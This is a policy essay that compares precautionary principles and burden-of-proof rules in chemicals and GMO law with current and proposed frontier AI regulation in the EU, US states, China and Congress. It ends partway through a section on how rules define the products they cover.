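# Lessons of precautionary environmental law for frontier AI rules

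## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. It grew out of Swedish and West German environmental law around 1970, entered several treaties on the sea, the climate and biological diversity, and has been part of the EU's founding treaties since 1992. Its supporters usually start from past failures, and asbestos is the standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded a possible link with lung disease because it was unproven, and that when proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Legislators drafting rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must now decide whether a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it or the state has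 to show that the product is dangerous before stopping it. Chemicals regulators have faced the same choice for half a century.

The principle has no single authoritative wording. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, cite a catalogue of 19 interpretations, some of which would lead a regulator to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

### From Vorsorge to the Commission's guidelines

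The German word *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight, or care in advance. German law already required the authorities to avert dangers, meaning damage they could foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier and aims to keep dangers from arising at all, according to *Precautionary principle*, a guide from Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. To do this, the guide says, the state may act on incomplete knowledge. The Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974, a basis for West German rules on air pollution, noise and the safety of industrial plants, includes this aim in its first section, which the agency reproduces in *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*. The federal government named precaution as a guiding principle in its environmental report of 1976 and again in guidelines of 1986, which separated identifiable risks from those not yet proved. The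 Danish EPA's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* explains that authorities who follow the principle must act on both kinds.

Sweden may have adopted the principle earlier. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* says that under Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, the authorities did not have to show that an activity would have a particular effect. A risk that was not too remote was enough to justify protective measures or a ban.

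Ministers of the North Sea states took up the idea in 1987, declaring that it might be necessary to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they went much further and promised action on substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, even with "no scientific evidence" of a causal link between emissions and effects. An annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints both passages. The ministers used the language of precaution both for acting on imperfect evidence of cause and for acting on none.

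Lawyers most often quote the version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." action to prevent environmental degradation. The principle covers only serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures, and states need only apply the approach "according to their capabilities". It also rules out only one reason for delay, so a government that does nothing about a suspected hazard does not breach it as long as it has some reason other than scientific uncertainty. In the same year, the EU's member states wrote into the Maastricht Treaty that Community environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", but they did not define the principle.

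The Wingspread Statement of January 1998 is much bolder but has no government backing. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American campaigning organisation, and its partners brought 32 scholars, scientists, treaty negotiators and activists to a conference centre in Wisconsin. The participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It adds that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof, and it omits the qualifiers "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". *The Precautionary Principle*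 (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998), a fact sheet written to accompany the statement, gives the approval of medicines as an existing example, since a manufacturer must demonstrate that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

The European Commission's Communication followed in February 2000. The EU's member governments had asked for clear guidelines in April 1999, and the Commission also wanted to answer the suspicion that precaution was a cover for protectionism. The document is not binding, but it is still the fullest official account of how an authority should use the principle. The EU courts have since recognised precaution as a general principle of law.

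### Three versions and one chemical

Wiener and Rogers sort the many wordings of the principle into three versions. In the first, uncertainty does not bar action, and in the second, it requires action. In the third, the activity may not go ahead until the company proves that it poses no risk or only an acceptable risk. Principle 15 belongs to the first version, while the Wingspread Statement combines the second and third.

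Much depends on the choice. Suppose a company wants to waterproof children's coats with a new compound, V. One team of researchers found liver damage in rats given large doses, while another found none at smaller doses. Nobody has measured how much V passes through human skin.

Under the first version, the agency may restrict V, and the company cannot defeat the restriction just because nobody has proved harm to children. The agency may also decide, after weighing the matter, to leave V alone. Under the second version, the agency must act. It might order a warning label, cap the concentration or keep V out of children's clothing, but it may not simply wait for better studies. Under the third version, the company may not sell coats containing V until it has run the skin test and shown that V is acceptably safe.

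If nobody has studied V, the first two versions allow it to go on sale, because both require some sign of a threat. If a legislator adopts the third version for a whole class of products, as EU law does for pesticides and food additives, the same lack of evidence keeps V off the market. This is probably the most important difference between the versions for new technologies, because there is often little evidence that a new product is either safe or harmful.

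Wiener and Rogers point out a weakness in each version. The first rules out a bad argument, since full certainty never exists, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The second is hard to apply because when the cause of a harm is unclear, it is also unclear which measure would prevent it. The third can over-regulate if the standard of proof is too demanding. Read literally, it could even prevent its own use, because a regulation is also a human activity and its proponents would have to prove it safe.

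### Defaults, burdens and two kinds of error

The default, in legal terms, is what the law allows before anyone has proved or decided anything. V can be sold by default under the first two versions but not under the third. Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply evidence and loses if it falls short. The burden normally lies on whoever wants to move away from the default, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against talk of "shifting" it. It is more useful to ask who has to prove what, and to what standard. The standard is a separate choice from who bears the burden. Defenders of a reversed burden have in mind that a company would prove safety up to some threshold, just as opponents of a product now have to prove harm up to some threshold. Critics often assume that the company would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would indeed stop almost everything.

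Under any arrangement, regulators will make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is regulating something harmless, as when the agency bans a harmless V and families go without a good raincoat. A false negative is failing to regulate something harmful, as when the agency allows V and it damages children's livers. With the same evidence, a rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other. Researchers usually guard harder against false positives, because a false claim in the scientific record misleads later work. Several philosophers argue that regulators have a different job and should guard harder against false negatives.

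In 1978, the economist Talbot Page argued for leaning that way because a false negative harms health and nature, while a false positive costs only money. Wiener and Rogers reply that a restriction can also do harm. If the agency bans V and the manufacturer goes back to an older, more toxic coating, the children are worse off. This reply seems correct, so a strict default is not automatically the cautious one. But it does not show that the two errors are equally serious in a particular case, which depends on the alternatives to the product.

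Defaults also affect how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for harm. If it must show safety before selling, it has a reason to run tests. American chemicals in the 1990s fit this account. Raffensperger and colleagues cite a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, according to which 71% of some 3,000 high-priority chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. The group advocates stricter rules, and missing data are not evidence of danger, but the figure suggests that a permissive default may produce little information by itself. The United States was not consistently permissive, though. Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar and critic of the principle, notes that Congress built precaution into some important statutes without using the term.

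### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission separates the decision to act from the choice of measure. The principle applies only once officials have identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated the risk as far as the data permit but cannot determine it with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision about how much risk a society will accept. Legitimate responses can include doing nothing, funding research or warning the public. The Commission's approach is the first of the three versions, with many procedural requirements added.

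If the authorities do act, the Communication has six conditions for the measure.

- Proportionality. The measure should fit the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. Officials should consider milder options that protect equally well, and they should count harm that will surface only ten or twenty years after exposure.
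- Non-discrimination. Comparable situations call for the same treatment, and a product's country of origin is no ground for a stricter rule.
- Consistency. The measure should resemble those already in force in similar areas where the data are complete.
- Weighing of costs and benefits. Officials compare action with inaction, over the short and the long term. They should include an economic analysis where one is feasible, but public acceptability also counts, and the protection of health outweighs economic considerations.
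- Review. The measure stays in place while the science is incomplete and the risk is too high to impose on society. Research must continue in the meantime, and officials must re-examine the measure as results come in. What ends it is new knowledge, and there need not be a fixed date.
- Assignment of the burden of proof. The measure may make a particular party responsible for producing the missing scientific evidence.

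Wiener and Rogers, who worked for the Commission as a policy adviser, call the Communication one of the most nuanced and balanced versions of the principle. They find it close to the American guidelines of the time, which required agencies to use sound science and maximise net benefits. Other academics, whose criticisms the OECD collects, object more strongly that the Communication does not define the principle, set a minimum level of evidence for invoking it, provide a way to rank hazards or address cases in which reducing one risk raises another. Both judgements can be right, because the Communication's conditions constrain how an authority acts once it has decided to act but leave that decision almost entirely to politics.

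The European Commission's Communication allows officials to place the burden of proof on the producer, manufacturer or importer case by case, but rules this out as a general principle. IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*, a briefing from an environmental think tank, treats this reversed burden as part of the principle itself. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), instead reports that most experts think the principle does not call for any specific measure, whether a ban or a reversed burden. The second account describes EU law more accurately, because a reversed burden exists where legislators have written it into a particular statute.

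### Supplying the data and persuading the regulator

"Burden of proof" covers both a duty to supply data and a duty to persuade, and a legislator can assign them separately. The party with the duty to persuade loses the case if the evidence leaves doubt. A law could require the maker of V to run the skin tests and hand over the results, yet leave V on sale unless the agency proves a risk. Alternatively, a public laboratory could run the tests, and V would stay off the market if the results were unclear. The duty to persuade can also shift to the other party during a case. According to the Umweltbundesamt, German environmental law lets the state act once it has plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk must then refute them.

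REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, combines several of these arrangements. With exceptions, notably for small quantities, a company may not make or sell a substance until it has registered it by filing a data dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). After that, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk to impose an EU-wide ban or limit, called a restriction. The rules are stricter for dangerous substances on a special list, which nobody may use after a set date without a time-limited permission called an authorisation. To get one, an applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026), no major change to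 REACH was in prospect in August 2026.

EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) prohibits anyone from releasing a GMO into the environment, or selling one as food or feed, until the authorities have approved it. The applicant must supply the safety data and persuade the authorities that the product will not harm human health, animal health or the environment. If they remain in doubt, the product stays off the market.

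## What frontier AI rules require developers to show

Developers in the EU and the United States may release a frontier model without a permit, whereas EU law requires one for releasing a GMO. They often have to publish or file safety information, but an authority that wants to stop a release usually has to show why it should be stopped. China requires something closer to a permit, but its rules focus mainly on the content that chatbots produce.

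Frontier AI rules and proposals combine licensing, disclosure and audit. Licensing bars anyone from releasing a model until an authority permits it. Disclosure rules require developers to reveal what they have tested and how they manage risk, and audit rules require an outside check.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date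 from which the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not specify how good an evaluation has to be. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A signatory writes down in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests each new model against that level, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a report with its reasoning and evidence. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

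The report does not need the AI Office's approval. If the Office has doubts, it can demand documents or evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This resembles registration and restriction under REACH, except that REACH prescribes much of the testing that goes into a dossier, while a signatory to the Code chooses many of its own methods and sets its own threshold of acceptable risk.

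### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law does not require state approval for a release and contains no special power to stop one.

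*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislatures may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53's drafters meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain some means of checking. This should yield more information than a permissive default usually does, without changing the default. Anthropic endorsed the bill for relying on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed.

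Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which changed the act from a safety standard to a disclosure rule.

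Illinois's SB 315 shares a core of frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections with the other two state measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as the main feature that sets the Illinois bill apart. The Forum reported that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and by late July a congressional office was listing it among existing state statutes.

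Other states may require more. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* lists auditor accreditation and safety standards among the next steps advocates are discussing.

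### China's filing duty

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. Although this is legally a filing, officials examine the material and may send it back, and companies wait for acceptance before they launch, so in practice the requirement is a form of licensing.

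China's tests mostly concern unacceptable content, whereas American and European legislators worry about catastrophic risk. Official guidance from 2024 tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Unacceptable answers include political content that the state forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to help someone attack a power grid. The duty also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. China's experience shows that a government can require large numbers of AI services to get clearance before launch, but it reveals little about whether regulators could judge catastrophic risk in the same way.

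### Voluntary review in Washington

No US federal law requires developers to have a model assessed before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

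By October the administration had a framework for these reviews but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. A company may refuse a review, so this is not licensing in the legal sense. But a developer that needs the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. It would then in effect need a licence, with no published test and no clear route of appeal.

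### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It succeeded a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which already required large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, and lists no later action.

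The duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a transparency report before or at release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for an annual independent audit. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously.

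Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. Although this requirement resembles licensing, the statement contains only the company's name, addresses, owners and contact details, whereas a REACH registration dossier contains data on hazards. The government learns from the statement who is building frontier models, and other provisions cover safety evidence.

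The annual audit checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, provided the framework met the federal minimum requirements. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and it must report at least every six months. The bill defines good enough as reducing risk until a model's anticipated benefits are greater than its catastrophic risk. This resembles the weighing of benefits and risks for authorisation under REACH, but without the condition about suitable alternatives. The bill's test is also applied on a regular schedule, and a model does not have to pass it before release.

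The bill licenses the verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict even though the developer is its client.

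A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model in two stages, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait. A final order requires a written finding that the risk exists and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

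At a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer then goes to court, the judge may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the developer has the harder task at that stage. The order normally stays in force while the case continues. These powers are considerable but meant for emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace* fairly describes the proposal as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers attached. A developer never has to prove that its model is safe as a condition of selling it.

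The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. If Congress passed the bill, federal rules would largely replace the state rules.

### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. They have published no text, so its contents are known only from press reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays that it would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring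 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

The draft would make the developer supply evidence when the Secretary asks for it, but it is less clear whether the developer would also have to persuade the Secretary that the model is safe. If the Secretary could block a model merely because the evidence was unsatisfactory, the developer would bear the burden of proof once asked. If the Secretary had to show that the model was dangerous, the draft would work more like the FRONTIER Act. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

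Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition of other organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September to demand binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Two weeks later, Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November elections and the new Congress.

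### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises its terms. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

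Anthropic's draft bill, California's law and the FRONTIER Act all use the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* put in its headline. Under all three, the authorities may act on a risk of such harm before it occurs. The critics' two main objections concern who can stop a model and who checks it.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, objects that Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. He is right about the order of events. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend the model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge before it could block the model, which would presumably stay available until then. An independent judge would better protect developers from a politically motivated suspension, but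 any delay would leave the public exposed to the model's risks for longer.

The other objection is that outside evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Stanciuc's readers that he expects auditors to compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft has no penalty, such as the loss of a licence, to deter auditors from lenient work. Payment by the developer is not in itself the problem, since both bills allow some form of it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry".

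Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it. The draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Rewriting that clause could address the complaint that the bill would displace too much state law, but it would not change the procedure for blocking a model or the absence of licences for evaluators.

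### A proposal for testing before release

On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published its own bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because testing would be required before use, it would also cover models that a company runs only on its own computers.

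Of the four federal proposals, this bill is the closest to EU law on GMOs. How similar they are depends on what would happen after an inconclusive test. If the developer could proceed unless the tester found a danger, the bill would be a mandatory audit with a deadline. It would amount to licensing only if the developer had to wait for a favourable verdict. The Institute's short summary of the bill does not make clear which rule would apply.

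None of the four proposals has become law. Bills now in Congress have little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Many have called the large Democratic gains in the November elections a "blue tidal wave", according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year, which may bring information to light even if Congress passes no statute.

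### Who has to prove what

The table compares the rules and proposals as of December 2026. Most require the developer to supply information but leave the authorities to make the case for taking a model off the market.

| Rule and type | What the developer must do | When | Who checks | Power to stop a release | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (disclosure, some audit); in force | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Throughout the model's life; signatories report by the time of release | AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developer to show compliance; Commission to justify stopping a model |
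| California SB 53 (disclosure); in force | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents | Reports before or at release | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; attorney general enforces | No special power | State, to prove a violation |
| New York RAISE Act (disclosure); from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Reports before or at release; incidents within 72 hours | State officials | No special power | State, to prove a violation |
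| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure and audit); enacted in 2026 | Much as in California, and undergo independent audits | Reports on models and incidents, with audits in addition | Independent auditors and state officials | No approval needed before release | State, to prove a violation |
| China's Interim Measures (licensing in practice); in force | Assess security, test answers and file the results | Before public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Regulator can withhold acceptance | Developer |
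| US executive order (voluntary review); June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; companies may offer access | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | None in law | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (disclosure and audit); proposed | Publish reports; larger developers also need a framework, audits and, at the top tier, a licensed verifier | Reports before or at release; audits yearly; verification at least every six months | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary at the hearing; developer if it challenges a final order in court |
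| Senate draft (duty of care); no published text | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks and supply proof on request | Unsettled | Commerce Department; role of outside testers in dispute | Government could block certain models | Developer to supply proof; burden of persuasion unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft (disclosure and audit); leaked | Undergo checks by registered evaluators | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
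| AI Threat Prevention Act (mandatory testing, possibly licensing); proposed | Obtain independent safety tests | Before use or deployment | Independent testers | Outright ban on the most dangerous systems | Developer to obtain the tests; burden of persuasion unspecified in the summary |

The type of rule matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two competent teams test a new model and disagree about whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In California, the developer may release the model and publish a summary of its assessments. In the EU, the developer may also release it if it judges the risk acceptable, though the AI Office can intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the Secretary made at least a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. A true licensing rule would keep the model off the market until somebody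 had resolved the disagreement.

### How frontier models differ from chemicals and crops

Legislators who borrow from chemicals or GMO law have to allow for several differences.

Very few companies develop frontier AI, whereas ECHA holds registrations for more than 20,000 substances from thousands of companies. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A regulator could therefore give each developer a dedicated team, which ECHA could never do for each substance. But with so few companies, a regulator may depend on them for expertise, and a single refusal could remove a large share of the leading products from the market.

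New versions of a frontier model appear within months of each other. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A chemical's structure stays the same, so a toxicity test from ten years ago can still be informative. A developer may change a model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and earlier tests may then no longer describe it. An approval process that takes several years, as EU approval of a GMO can, would often outlast the model's commercial life.

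Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a report by the time of release. An emergency order under the bill could also extend to models that others build from the original, but officials would still have to find the people holding copies. Releasing chemicals or modified crops can also be irreversible, because persistent pollutants remain in soil and water for decades and a modified plant can cross with wild relatives. But a copied model remains fully functional and is almost free to copy again, and its users can deliberately make it more dangerous.

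Under REACH, an applicant seeks authorisation to use a substance in a specified way, such as plating metal parts, and the agency can examine how workers come into contact with it. A single frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and run a company's accounts, and a regulator cannot list all its uses in advance or estimate exposure for each. The regulator could restrict particular uses, but an ability that helps a defender find flaws in software also helps an attacker. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the verifier to weigh a model's overall benefits against its catastrophic risk, which means adding up many uncertain benefits.

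Rivalry between states also affects what a country risks by being cautious. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise not to slow "the innovation that keeps America competitive", and Conner says it is unclear whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Governments compete over chemicals and seeds too, but a country that bans a pesticide rarely fears for its military position, while one that delays its own frontier models might. Market rules help only in part. The EU can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, as it already does for chemicals, but a cyberattack can reach Europe from a model that was never for sale in the EU.

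## Which products the rules cover

Before legislators assign a burden of proof, they have to define which products it applies to. Environmental law has four main criteria for this: how the product was made, how much of it a company sells, a measured property of the product, and the family it belongs to. All four criteria miss some dangerous products and cover some harmless ones, and companies have found ways around most of them.

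### How the product was made

The EU's 2001 directive on GMOs applies to organisms whose genetic material has changed in a way that does not occur naturally. Purnhagen and Wesseler, in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, point out that whether the directive applies therefore depends mainly on how an organism was produced, although the assessment that follows is of the product. The directive exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations without inserting foreign DNA. They traditionally did this by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful mutants. Gene editing later let them change DNA at a chosen point, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered that too.

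Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations went to court over herbicide-tolerant crops that had escaped GMO rules in this way. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court C-528/16*, the French government replied that any risks came from how farmers grew the crops, and that the new mutations resembled spontaneous ones. France's highest administrative court asked the EU judges how to interpret the directive.

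In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that every organism produced by mutagenesis is a GMO, even if breeders used radiation, because these methods alter DNA unnaturally. It read the directive's exemption for mutagenesis narrowly, since the preamble reserves it for techniques with many conventional uses and "a long safety record". Gene editing had no such record, and nobody had established its risks with certainty. It could achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and it produced new varieties far faster than random mutation. The court concluded that exempting gene editing would fail to respect the precautionary principle. Its *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that older mutagenesis techniques stayed outside the directive, though member states could regulate them themselves.

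It is reasonable to treat decades of uneventful use as evidence of safety. But under the ruling, the directive required full authorisation for a plant with one deliberate change and none for a plant with many random, unexamined mutations. The rule was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory can tell an edited plant from a natural mutant when their DNA is identical. An inspector then has to rely on the breeder's records.

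The European Parliament and Council responded with the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, dated 17 June 2026. According to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the ruling. It covers plants that breeders have edited at targeted points or given DNA from species the plant can crossbreed with. Plants with genes from any other species stay under the old GMO rules.

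The regulation has two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A plant edited at targeted points qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Each edit substitutes or inserts no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three edits.
- The plant has no more than 20 edits per monoploid genome, meaning a single set of chromosomes, so species with more sets may have more edits.
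- The breeder did not intend the edits to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance.

The breeder must submit DNA sequences and other evidence that the plant qualifies for category 1. For a field trial, the national authority then has 30 working days to prepare a report. The authority checks only whether the plant meets the criteria and does not assess its safety separately. Once a plant has category 1 status, GMO law no longer applies to it, though ordinary seed and food law does. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, with data requirements that vary from case to case.

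The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move from regulating how a plant was made to regulating its final genetic make-up. That is true of the numerical limits, but how a plant was made still matters. An edited herbicide-tolerant plant needs authorisation, while one bred with chemicals or radiation can still avoid it, even though the preamble says herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique".

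The limits also measure a plant's resemblance to nature rather than its safety. Changing a single nucleotide can make some crops tolerate a herbicide. The drafters therefore added the two excluded traits, so a plant can meet every numerical limit and still need authorisation.

Canada relies much more on traits. Its rules apply to "plants with novel traits", whatever technique the breeder used, and in the 1990s they covered herbicide-tolerant canola produced by chemical mutagenesis. This avoids the inconsistency in the EU's rules, but breeders have to judge whether a trait is new enough to count. *The Prometheus Principle* (Applegate, 2001) describes the American approach as product by product, in contrast with the EU's treatment of GMOs as a class. In practice, though, one important American trigger for regulation depended on process. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants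 if the developer had used material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium that commonly carries new genes into crops. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts avoided this rule for a herbicide-tolerant grass by inserting the genes with a gene gun and using no plant-pest DNA.

### How much of it a company sells

REACH requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and to submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure, since people and rivers are likely to come into contact with more of a substance that companies sell in bulk. Tonnage is also cheap to measure, and a company knows the figure before anyone has run a toxicity test.

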